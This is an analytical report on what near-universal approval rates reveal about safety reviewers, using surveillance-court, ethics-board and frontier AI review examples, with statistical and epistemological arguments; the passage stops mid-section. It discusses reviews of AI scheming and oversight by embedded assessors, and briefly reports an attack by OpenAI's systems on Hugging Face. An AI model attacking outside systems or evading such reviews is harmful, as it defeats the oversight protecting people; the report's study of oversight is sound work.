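# What High Pass Rates in Safety Reviews Reveal About Oversight Quality

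## Safety reviews, pass rates and the question they raise

A safety review checks an activity that could harm people, before it starts or while it is under way. Someone submits a case (such as the plan of a drug trial, a request to tap a telephone, or an AI model awaiting release), a reviewer compares it with a standard, and the reviewer or someone else decides. Many reviewers approve almost everything they see. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of formally decided submissions that a reviewer approves. People disagree sharply about what a very high pass rate means.

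Two American records show the difficulty. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government applications for intelligence warrants. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* counts 11 refusals among the 33,900 requests it received between 1979 and 2012. Coast IRB, a company that reviewed the ethics of medical studies for a fee, gave 356 approvals in 356 decisions over five years, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a 2009 hearing. Coast's chief executive replied at the hearing that the company had approved more studies than that and that the figure might cover only its audits.

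The two figures are nearly identical. Yet Clarke argues that the court's record is not evidence of neglect, while the members of Congress who questioned Coast had strong, separate reasons to think its reviewing was poor. What can anyone infer about a reviewer from such a high pass rate?

### Four kinds of review

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, describes the institutional review board, a panel of at least five people with varied backgrounds that examines research on human subjects. A company submits its trial plan, and the board can approve it, require changes or refuse it. To approve the plan, the board must find that it minimises risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that participants will give informed consent, and that the researchers will protect their privacy. By law,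 a trial of an experimental drug or device cannot begin until a board has approved it.

Reviews of advanced AI rarely combine all of this. Four kinds of review are relevant here, and someone other than the reviewer often has the power to stop what is being reviewed.

A *safety case* lays out evidence and reasoning to argue that a particular use of a system carries acceptably little risk. The developer, who wants the argument to be accepted, usually writes it, and a reviewer judges it. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A team of six outsiders examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One of its premises was that an AI would need the stealth of a top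 human expert to do severe harm. The team's counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. The team also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. The reviewers could publish their doubts but could not stop the model's use.

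OpenAI's practice is changing quickly. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still treated full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced them and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

In a *deployment review*, the developer decides whether to put a model into use. At OpenAI, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees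 those decisions. The standard for deploying a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold is that the associated risks be "sufficiently minimized". (The company has since been reworking its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.) Anyone calculating a pass rate has to choose whether to count the group's recommendations or leadership's decisions, since a model that the group opposed and leadership released would be a refusal in the first count and an approval in the second.

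*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find out how it fails, and a *red-team sign-off* is the testers' statement of their findings before release. The developer supplies the model and normally decides whether to release it. Such testing can change the model the public gets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then fixed. But standards for working with outside assessors are still new, and developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Testers may also list failures without giving a verdict. There is then no pass to count, and a later claim that the model "passed red-teaming" is the developer's own interpretation.

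An *audit*, roughly as Brundage and colleagues define it, examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the applicable standards. They distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. An audit may do both. The organisation opens its records, the auditor writes the conclusion, and a board, regulator, insurer or customer acts on it. An auditor can withhold a clean report, but someone else has to order a halt. Audits vary greatly in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance based on how much the auditor takes on trust. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

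Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how one safety assessment divides powers between the reviewer and the developer. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, agreed to spend six weeks, starting in December 2026, assessing OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests, and can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, will disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The published terms do not give Transluce the power to delay or block a model.

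### Sound submissions, misses and false refusals

This report uses the same terms for courts, ethics boards and AI companies' advisory groups so that they can be compared. The *submitter* is the person or organisation that asks for approval. A submission is *sound* if it meets the standard that the review exists to enforce, and *unsound* if it does not, whatever the reviewer decides. Soundness also does not depend on the outcome, so a reckless trial is unsound even if it harms nobody.

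The definition works only where the standard is specific. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so the outside team had to define it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. A company may also apply more than one standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, operates alongside its *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. In principle, a model could be sound under only one of them.

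Once the standard is fixed, every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Sound submission | Unsound submission |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | Correct approval | Miss |
| Reviewer refuses | False refusal | Correct refusal |

The *miss rate*, *m*, is the probability that the reviewer approves an unsound submission. The *false refusal rate*, *f*, is the probability that the reviewer refuses a sound one. The *sound share*, *q*, is the proportion of sound submissions among those that reach a decision.

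Suppose a board decides 100 cases, 90 of them sound. It wrongly refuses 9 of the sound cases and wrongly approves 2 of the 10 unsound ones. Its false refusal rate is 10 per cent, its miss rate is 20 per cent and its pass rate is 83 per cent. The miss rate is the share of unsound cases that the board approves, which is easy to confuse with the share of approvals that are unsound. The second figure can be low even when the miss rate is high, and here it is 2 in 83, or about 2.4 per cent.

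In practice, evaluators aren't given the number 90. They can fill in the rows of the table from records of approvals and refusals, but most of the work of judging a reviewer is figuring out the columns.

### Three explanations of near-universal approval

Suppose a reviewer approves 99 of every 100 submissions. The favorable explanation is *rigorous review* of a good pool. The reviewer has a low miss rate and would probably refuse or change an unsound case, but submitters drop or repair almost all of these before review.

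Critics usually have *captured review* in mind, where reviewers put the submitter's interest ahead of the standard. This can happen without bribery. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict inside AI companies, which compete on speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. They also point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

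The remaining possibility is *ineffective review*, in which the reviewer is independent and means well but lacks the skill, time or access to find defects. Public argument tends to overlook this possibility. When a critic alleges capture, the reviewer offers proof of independence, which may be sound but doesn't show that the reviewer can find defects. Brundage and colleagues treat independence and expertise as separate requirements with separate remedies. To protect independence, they propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These measures don't teach auditors how to examine a language model, and for expertise they suggest subcontracting and consortia.

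Time also limits what reviewers can do. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about four person-months, and it covered one published argument about one kind of risk. Even an honest reviewer with only a week before a launch would be unlikely to be as thorough.

The most contested issue in the current dispute over AI reviewers is access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work,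 that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The objection was to how little the assessors could see, and nobody in this exchange accused them of bias.

A review can fail in the same way if it comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such testing could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's systems made that year on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was working to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not affect the point about timing.

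Captured and ineffective review need different fixes, which is the main reason to distinguish them. Extra training does little for a reviewer that would lose its contract by refusing approval, and a panel that cannot understand what it reads will gain little from a change in who appoints and pays it. The two problems can also make each other worse. A submitter who controls what an independent reviewer sees can make the review ineffective without influencing the reviewer's judgement.

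A low standard complicates all three explanations. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, attributed its approvals to the law, which requires only a modest showing of probable cause, and denied that the judges were spineless or too deferential. Clarke replies that approval rates should then fall where the government has to prove more. Yet judges also approve more than 99 per cent of warrants that let police delay telling a person about a search, even though the government must justify both the search and the delay. Clarke's reply is fair, since it shows that near-universal approval does not require an unusually low standard. But a low standard can still affect approvals, because lowering it turns some unsound submissions into sound ones, which a rigorous reviewer will then rightly approve. A captured or ineffective reviewer would have approved most of them anyway. An evaluator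 has to judge the standard separately from the reviewer who applies it, because a reviewer can apply a weak standard faithfully and still leave the public badly protected.

### The evidence to ask for

Six kinds of evidence can help tell the explanations apart. The list below runs roughly from records that should already exist to evidence that someone has to create or wait for. Incentives come last because they indicate which way a reviewer might lean but don't show that it has made a mistake.

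1. Withdrawals: how many cases did submitters drop before a decision? Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* records an event of this kind from September 2026, and a pass rate that covers only formal decisions can leave such events out.
2. Revisions: what did the reviewer make submitters change, and did the changes affect safety or only the paperwork?
3. Blind tests: does the reviewer catch a flaw that somebody planted, and does it reach the same decision on a case it does not know has been judged before?
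4. Re-checks: when independent reviewers repeat the work on a sample of approved cases, do they agree?
5. Later outcomes: how often did approved cases go wrong in ways that the review should have foreseen?
6. Incentives: who chooses and pays the reviewer, and what does a refusal cost it?

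## What a pass rate can show by itself

Approvals come from two places. Some go to sound submissions that the reviewer did not wrongly refuse, and these make up *q*(1 − *f*) of all decisions. The others go to unsound submissions that the reviewer missed, and these make up (1 − *q*)*m*. Adding the two gives the formula:

pass rate = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*m*

For the board in the earlier example, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The example supplied all three quantities, but an evaluator knows only the pass rate. Infinitely many combinations of the three quantities could produce that same rate.

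### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each decide 20,000 cases. Almost all of A's cases are sound, and A catches 95 per cent of the unsound ones. A fifth of B's cases are unsound, and B approves nearly every case.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound share (*q*) | 99.5% | 80% |
| False refusal rate (*f*) | 1% | 0% |
| Miss rate (*m*) | 5% | 92.65% |
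| Correct approvals | 19,701 | 16,000 |
| Misses | 5 | 3,706 |
| False refusals | 199 | 0 |
| Correct refusals | 95 | 294 |
| Pass rate | 98.53% | 98.53% |

Both reviewers approve 19,706 cases. About 0.03 per cent of A's approvals are unsound, against about 19 per cent of B's.

Reading the refusals would mislead an evaluator further. All of B's refusals are correct and two-thirds of A's are mistakes, so anyone who counted successful appeals would think B the better reviewer. B also stops three times as many unsound cases as A, because forty times as many reach it. The difference in quality shows only when an evaluator compares each reviewer's approvals with the result of approving everything. If A had approved everything, 0.5 per cent of its approvals would have been unsound, and its review cut that share by a factor of about 20. B's review cut the share from 20 per cent to 18.8 per cent.

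By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose an evaluator knows that a reviewer is either A or B and thinks A is three times as likely. A pass rate of 98.53 per cent is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, even after another million decisions at the same rate.

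In practice, evaluators rarely have to tell apart two fully specified reviewers. They want to know whether the miss rate is low or high, and they are also unsure what share of submissions is sound. The pass rate can then shift the odds that the miss rate is low, but the shift depends on what they already believe about the submissions. Suppose a strict reviewer has A's error rates, a lax one has B's, and the pool of submissions is either good (99.5 per cent sound) or poor (80 per cent sound). The strict reviewer would approve 98.5 per cent of the good pool and 80.2 per cent of the poor one. The lax reviewer would approve nearly 100 per cent of the good pool and 98.5 per cent of the poor one. A long record of 98.5 per cent approvals could therefore come from either a strict reviewer with a good pool or a lax reviewer with a poor one.

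An evaluator who thinks only one pool in ten is good should find that pass rate nine times as probable under a lax reviewer as under a strict one. The ratio reverses for an evaluator who thinks nine pools in ten are good. The same pass rate can therefore make one careful evaluator trust the reviewer more and another trust the reviewer less, because they disagree about the pool. Both calculations also assume that the reviewer doesn't affect the pool, which is doubtful because submitters may hold back weak cases from a reviewer they expect to refuse them.

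### When the rate is informative

The pass rate is much more useful when an evaluator knows the unsound share, 1 − *q*, from another source. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are unsound and a reviewer refuses 10. Even if all 10 refused submissions were unsound, the other 90 unsound ones passed, so the miss rate is at least 90 per cent.

The general version follows from the refusal rate, which is *qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*). The first term is the share of wrongful refusals and cannot be negative, so the refusal rate is at least (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives:

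*m* ≥ 1 − (refusal rate) / (unsound share)

The miss rate equals this minimum only if the reviewer never refuses a sound case. In the example, a false refusal rate of half a per cent would raise the miss rate from 90 per cent to 94.5. The minimum also drops quickly as the share of unsound cases falls. With 1 per cent of cases refused, it is 80 per cent if 5 per cent of cases are unsound and 50 per cent if 2 per cent are. If 1 per cent or fewer are unsound, the minimum is zero, and the evaluator learns nothing about the miss rate from the pass rate.

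The surveillance court refused 11 of 33,900 requests, or about 0.03 per cent. If one request in a hundred was unsound when the judges ruled on it, they missed at least about 97 per cent of the unsound ones. A defender of the court therefore has to argue that far fewer than one in a hundred was unsound, and the evidence for that has to come from how the government prepares its requests.

When the unsound share is known, the bound can sometimes show that a reviewer misses many of the unsound cases. But a high pass rate cannot show that the reviewer misses few of them, at any realistic unsound share. A reviewer who refuses 1 per cent of cases might be catching every unsound one, or might be approving every unsound one and occasionally refusing a sound one by mistake. Defending the reviewer therefore always requires other evidence.

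One way to know what share of submissions are unsound is to make the submissions yourself. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a laboratory that slipped fabricated cases into its analysts' ordinary work. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the analysts completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily. The people running the programme knew the right answers, so this perfect score is evidence of competence in a way that a perfect approval rate is not. The evidence is a little weaker because the analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests, including some toxicology cases where the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer.

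Independent experts could instead judge a random sample of real submissions before the reviewer sees them, but their own mistakes would then matter a lot. Suppose that 1 per cent of submissions are unsound, and the experts catch all of these but also wrongly judge 5 per cent of the sound ones to be unsound. They would report that about 6 per cent of submissions are unsound. If the reviewer refused only 1 per cent, comparing the two figures would suggest that the reviewer had missed at least 83 per cent of unsound submissions, even if the reviewer had made no errors.

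Later discoveries provide a third way to assess a reviewer, without an estimate of the share of cases that were unsound. Suppose a reviewer made 1,000 decisions, 10 of them refusals, and investigators later establish that 30 of the approved cases fell short of the standard on the day of approval, which takes more evidence than a bad outcome. The reviewer missed at least 30 unsound cases and caught at most 10, so it missed at least three-quarters of the unsound cases.

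### Short records

All of this treats the observed pass rate as exact, which is reasonable for a court with tens of thousands of decisions. But a committee that reviews major AI models may have decided only a handful of cases, which is too few to treat its rate as exact.

Suppose a reviewer has approved 20 submissions out of 20. If it refuses each case with probability *r*, the chance of 20 approvals in a row is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 13.9 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any refusal probability from zero to about 14 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, here 15 per cent. That estimate is too crude for five approvals out of five, where the exact limit is 45 per cent. For Coast IRB's 356 out of 356, the limit is about 0.8 per cent.

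These limits apply to how often the reviewer refuses the cases it receives, but they are easily misread as limits on its miss rate. If a tenth of submissions are unsound, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 20 in a row about one time in eight, because no unsound case turned up. That reviewer would have almost no chance of approving 356 in a row, though the chance would be about 3 per cent if only one submission in a hundred were unsound. Coast's record is long enough to be hard to defend under most assumptions about its pool, whereas a record of 20 is too short to be strong evidence against a reviewer.

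The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty reviews of successive versions of one product by the same team provide less evidence than twenty independent reviews, since a blind spot in one will probably recur in the others. Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide how little evidence there is for one kind. The forensic laboratory's 901 completed tests included only 10 in digital forensics, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in that discipline.

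Richard Feynman made a similar point about spaceflight in an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He wrote that if the chance of failure really were as low as 1 in 100,000, engineers would see only perfect flights and couldn't calculate a precise figure from them. If the chance were larger, a reasonable number of flights would include troubles and near failures, as NASA's had. In a safety review, the equivalent of a near failure is a case that the reviewer almost refused or approved only after major changes. A count of approvals and refusals doesn't distinguish these cases from other approvals, though they may be most of the evidence in a short record.

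### Whether the reviewer would have refused

The miss rate raises the question of whether the reviewer would have withheld a particular approval if the case had been unsound. In 1981 Robert Nozick applied the same test to beliefs, arguing that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Philosophers call such a belief *sensitive*. By analogy, an approval is sensitive if the reviewer would not have approved an unsound version of the same case.

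Sensitivity is closely related to the miss rate, but the miss rate is an average over unsound cases, so a low miss rate can hide a total failure to notice one kind of defect. An ethics board might catch every bad consent form but never notice a dangerous dose. Its approvals would then be sensitive to problems with consent but not to problems with dosing.

It also matters which unsound version of a proposal one imagines. Piller's *Beware of Safety* sets out the standard account, in which one considers the situation closest to the actual one in which the claim is false. For a drug trial, that might be a dose slightly too high for patients with weak kidneys. A board may approve that dose even if it would certainly refuse a plan to give everyone ten times the lethal dose. Reviewers who defend themselves by pointing to outrageous proposals they would reject are answering a much easier question.

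*Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) defines sensitivity with the further condition that the person uses the same method in the imagined case as in the real one. It explains why with an example from Nozick. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks healthy and concludes that he is well. If he were ill, his parents would keep him away and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe it. Yet most people would say that she knows he is well, because she looked at him and looking is a reliable method. Holding the method fixed gives this intuitive answer, since the imagined case, where she relies on what the parents tell her, no longer counts against her knowledge.

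Suppose an outside tester reads a developer's full test results and would have objected had they been bad. By the definition, its approval is sensitive. But if the results had been bad, the developer might have sent a summary instead, and the tester might have approved that. The review would then have failed even though the tester was good at reading full results. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the reviewer would have objected to bad results, first assuming its access stays the same and then assuming the submitter acts as it would if it had something to hide. Transluce's commitment to disclose which requests OpenAI declined is useful here because it would show outsiders when OpenAI had limited what the reviewer could see.

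Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that there is no settled rule for where one method ends and another begins. "Reading the file" and "reading whatever the company sends" might describe the same work, so an evaluator has to say which method they are assessing.

Much recent epistemology prefers a different condition, called *safety* in a sense unrelated to accidents. Roughly, a belief is safe if the method behind it could not easily have led to a false one. If a board approves every plan from an exceptionally careful hospital without reading any of them, its approvals are safe in this sense, because the plans could hardly have been unsound and the board could hardly have refused them. Clarke-Doane and Baras adopt a refinement from Timothy Williamson under which the method must also avoid error in sufficiently similar cases. Under that version, the approvals would stop being safe once careless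 hospitals began using the same board.

Piller argues that safe belief, so defined, serves no interest that an inquirer has. Someone who wants to find something out wants the right answer whichever way it turns out, much as a shopper takes her feet as given and wants shoes that match them. Sensitivity to the relevant differences is what protects her from error. Piller acknowledges that this is a minority view among philosophers, but it fits the evaluation of reviewers well. A patient joining a trial may care only that the plan is sound, but anyone deciding whether to keep, reform or abolish the board needs to know whether the board helped make it sound. In the example, the hospital deserves all the credit.

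### Assurance without evidence

Approval from a review that is insensitive to problems can be just as reassuring as approval from a sensitive one. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term *probative blindness* (*probative* means tending to prove) for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They find it in historical accidents and everyday safety work, and describe its features so that people can examine activities still under way.

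The term was already in use by 2014, when the software engineer John McDermid lectured on it. In *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2014) summarised the lecture as about people who ignore contrary evidence or do not look for it, and suggested that the idea could well apply to the 787's battery. Matthew Squair, to whom Bishop was replying, thought that the 787 team and the US aviation regulator had completely misunderstood the value and limits of testing in their situation. That is a slightly different fault, because people who are willing to hear bad news can still rely on a test that was never going to reveal a problem.

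The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is a clear example of unwarranted assurance. Fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official inquiry, traced the deeper causes to organisation, management and 30-year-old design flaws. In 2004 and 2005 the military had outsourced a safety case for the aircraft. The resulting mass of paperwork concluded that the aircraft was safe and missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave called the culture behind it "paper safety". The Nimrod was already unsound by any reasonable standard when the safety case appeared, so the conclusion was wrong even before the accident.

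One possible reason competent organisations pay for work of this kind is that it allows other work to proceed. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, observe that some safety documents serve as "enabling devices". These documents get work past an organisational obstacle, such as a contractual requirement, and can do so whatever the actual level of risk. Such a document succeeds once somebody accepts it, which can happen without anyone being dishonest or learning anything about the hazard.

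Audits can fail in the same way. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines investigators' statements in 44 major accident reports about what an audit could have done but did not, and identifies nine kinds of failure. Some audits misjudged how serious a threat was or let known problems get worse. Some focused on paperwork at the expense of operations, and some "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance. Because every report followed a major accident, the research cannot show how often audits fail in general, and the investigators knew the outcome when they judged what the auditors should have noticed. It does establish that a disaster can follow a glowing audit, as investigators have reported more than once.

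A second signature can also reassure people while adding little evidence. In firearms examination, a colleague often checks the first examiner's conclusion already knowing what it was. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes an examiner who reported a false match in a proficiency test and noted that a qualified colleague had independently verified it, though not blind. In the only empirical study of such verification in firearms work, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The gap was wider when the first examiner was more senior. Disagreement does not show which examiner was right. But if the second examiner mostly follows the first, agreement is nearly as probable when the first is wrong as when the first is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

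It remains unclear how common probative blindness is. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. The existing studies relied on interviews with practitioners about their own work and on accounts of big projects that were little more than detailed anecdotes. They consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, but note that the lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none, and that most other safety activities lack such evidence too.

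Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, fear that safety cases for frontier AI could inadvertently become paper safety. They argue that in much of the literature, developers treat a model as safe to deploy because they could not find problems in the finished model. By contrast, aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one of many steps. They accept that the evaluation methods are rigorous and that nobody in the field sets out to write confirmatory documents.

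How strongly a clean test result supports safety depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem if one existed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that the tests would detect it 30 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent. This is evidence of safety, but far weaker evidence than most readers would take from a report that testing found nothing.

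### A review that could never have refused

In the extreme case, a review cannot refuse any submission. Its miss rate is 100 per cent and its false refusal rate is zero, so the formula reduces to *q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 for any pool. None of its approvals is sensitive, even if every submission is sound.

Whether the step is also probatively blind depends on how people interpret it. If everyone treats it as registration, like filing a form so that an agency knows where a trial is taking place, nobody draws assurance from it, so nobody is misled. The same step becomes probatively blind, without any change in the review itself, when the submitter starts telling patients that a board approved the trial.

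A reviewer without the power to refuse approval can still produce good evidence. The outside team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case had no such power, and no decision depended on its findings, but they could have been sensitive to whether the model was sound. The test for an advisory review like this is whether its written report would have been different if the model had been unsound.

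A perfect record of approvals is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that refusal was impossible, since a capable reviewer would also approve every case in a sound pool. Goodin's *A Silent Safety Program* quotes the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia on a habit of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where management must examine a matter critically if nobody offers a dissenting opinion. The board contrasted this with NASA, whose safety programme it called "silent", a description that dated from the inquiry into the loss of Challenger.

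Someone evaluating a reviewer with no refusals can begin by asking it to describe a realistic submission that it would refuse and what would happen next. The ‌answer should cover who would receive the refusal, whether they could overrule it, and whether anyone had already announced a launch date. If the reviewer cannot describe such a submission, or the launch would have gone ahead anyway, the evaluator can learn almost nothing from its approvals about the cases it approved.

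## Why weak cases are seldom submitted

Clarke gives a reason why the government would rarely submit a request that the surveillance court was going to refuse. A defender of the court has to show that few requests were unsound. This is a slightly different claim, because the requests the court would refuse are the same as the unsound ones only if the court is good at its job.

### The argument for the surveillance court

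The court's hearings are *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears from one side only, here the government. Clarke's argument about them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Making a request costs the government something.
2. The government can usually predict how the court will rule.
3. So the government rarely makes a request that it expects to lose.

Preparing an application takes up the time of lawyers and intelligence staff, whom the Department of Justice has described as scarce experts diverted into compiling court papers. Clarke also points to the embarrassment of losing repeatedly in front of the same few judges. Someone with a hopeless case in an ordinary lawsuit can settle, but an agency that wants a warrant has nobody to settle with, so it either applies or goes without.

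The government can predict rulings partly because it has filed tens of thousands of requests and learned how the court treats them. The judges also reveal their views in advance. The court's staff lawyers write an analysis of each request for the judge on duty, who forms a preliminary view. A staff lawyer passes that view on to the government, which can add information or change the request before filing a final version.

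If the argument is right, other one-sided proceedings should be just as lopsided. Clarke collected figures for several.

| Proceeding | Period | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 99.97% |
| Ordinary wiretaps | 1968–2012 | 50,419 | 99.93% |
| Delayed-notice search warrants | Year to September 2008 | 763 | 99.6% |
| Extensions of the delay | Year to September 2008 | 528 | 99.8% |
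| Re-examinations of patents | 1981–2013 | 12,874 | 92% |
| Domestic abuse restraining orders, Connecticut | July 2009–July 2013 | – | 90% |

These figures count against some criticisms of the court. Theodore Ruger, a legal scholar, had called the government's success rate "unparalleled in any other American court", but the rate for ordinary wiretaps is almost identical. News reports had suggested that the court was deferential because Republican presidents appointed most of its judges. Clarke replies that the judges who rule on ordinary wiretaps are politically much more mixed and approve just as often. Laura Donohue's criticism is harder to answer. She told the Senate that the success rate raised a serious question about whether the court was performing its intended function. The similar rate for ordinary wiretaps could raise the same question about the other courts.

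One objection is that all these judges are too lax. Clarke calls it credible, but says that anyone who raises it is really objecting to one-sided hearings in general and should explain whether the objection extends to wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants. This reply is right as a point about fairness to one court, but it doesn't help establish whether the judges catch unsound requests, because the table would look the same if one-sided hearings made every judge lax. The comparison shows that near-universal approval is normal for warrant requests, but not whether it is harmless.

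Clarke also mentions a difference that weakens the comparison between the courts. Prosecutors usually use wiretap evidence at a trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. He writes that this does not happen with evidence gathered under the surveillance court's orders. The police therefore have a reason, unrelated to the approving judge, to prepare wiretap requests carefully. The two courts could have the same approval rate even if their requests differed in quality.

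The lower rates at the bottom of the table give the second premise a little support. Someone asking for protection from a violent partner has probably not done so many times before and has much to gain even from a request that might fail, so one would expect more refusals than among the government's warrant requests. But the difference would also appear if judges were stricter with requests for protection.

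### Priest and Klein on lawsuits

Clarke took the idea of selection from research on lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes go to trial and which settle. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain Priest and Klein's model and review four decades of work on it.

The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. Both sides estimate the position with some error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff values the claim more highly than the defendant does, by more than they would save by settling.

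Such a gap in optimism is much more likely in a close case. If the plaintiff places the dispute exactly at the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they put the plaintiff's chances at 50 per cent and 16 per cent. That difference may be enough to send them to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the two sides would disagree about the facts just as much, but they would put the plaintiff's chances at about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so they would have little reason to go to trial.

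Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. When both parties have the same amount at stake and predict outcomes very accurately, plaintiffs win about half of trials, no matter how strict the legal standard is.

By the same reasoning, Clarke expects an approval rate near 100 per cent. A dispute goes to trial only when both parties prefer that to settling, so the cases a plaintiff would clearly win are settled or dropped along with those the plaintiff would clearly lose. A request for approval needs only one willing party, so applicants still submit the requests that are clearly strong and hold back only those that are clearly weak.

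Priest and Klein concluded from their model that plaintiffs' win rates reveal nothing about the law, the judges or the quality of the cases. If pass rates revealed equally little about reviewers, an evaluator could ignore them. But as Klerman and Lee (2014) argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, selection is only partial, so win rates still support some valid inferences. Priest and Klein had assumed that 99 per cent of disputes settled, because only about 1 per cent went to trial. In fact, judges end many cases on motions before trial, and later research puts the American settlement rate at about two-thirds.

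Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test of the claim that win rates are uninformative. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, so they are more likely to sue their former employers over weak claims of discrimination. Plaintiffs won less often in recessions than at other times. If selection were complete, the win rate would have stayed the same, so the quality of the pool of cases affected it.

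There is also good evidence of selection. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for claims that did not. But a study of injury and other contingent-fee cases in New York found little or no selection, since the expected value of going to trial was almost the same as the typical settlement. The strength of selection evidently varies by setting.

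So a change in a reviewer's pass rate can be informative to an evaluator even when the level of the rate is not, though interpreting the change still requires assumptions. Gelbach (2016) shows that if stakes and costs can differ from case to case, a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce any rule that determines which cases go to trial.

### How much a request has to cost

Clarke's first premise is that requests are costly. How costly do they need to be?

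A request is worth making if the probability of approval exceeds *c*/*B*, where *c* is the cost of the request and *B* is the benefit of approval. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derives this condition for a company deciding whether to pay for a trial of its product.

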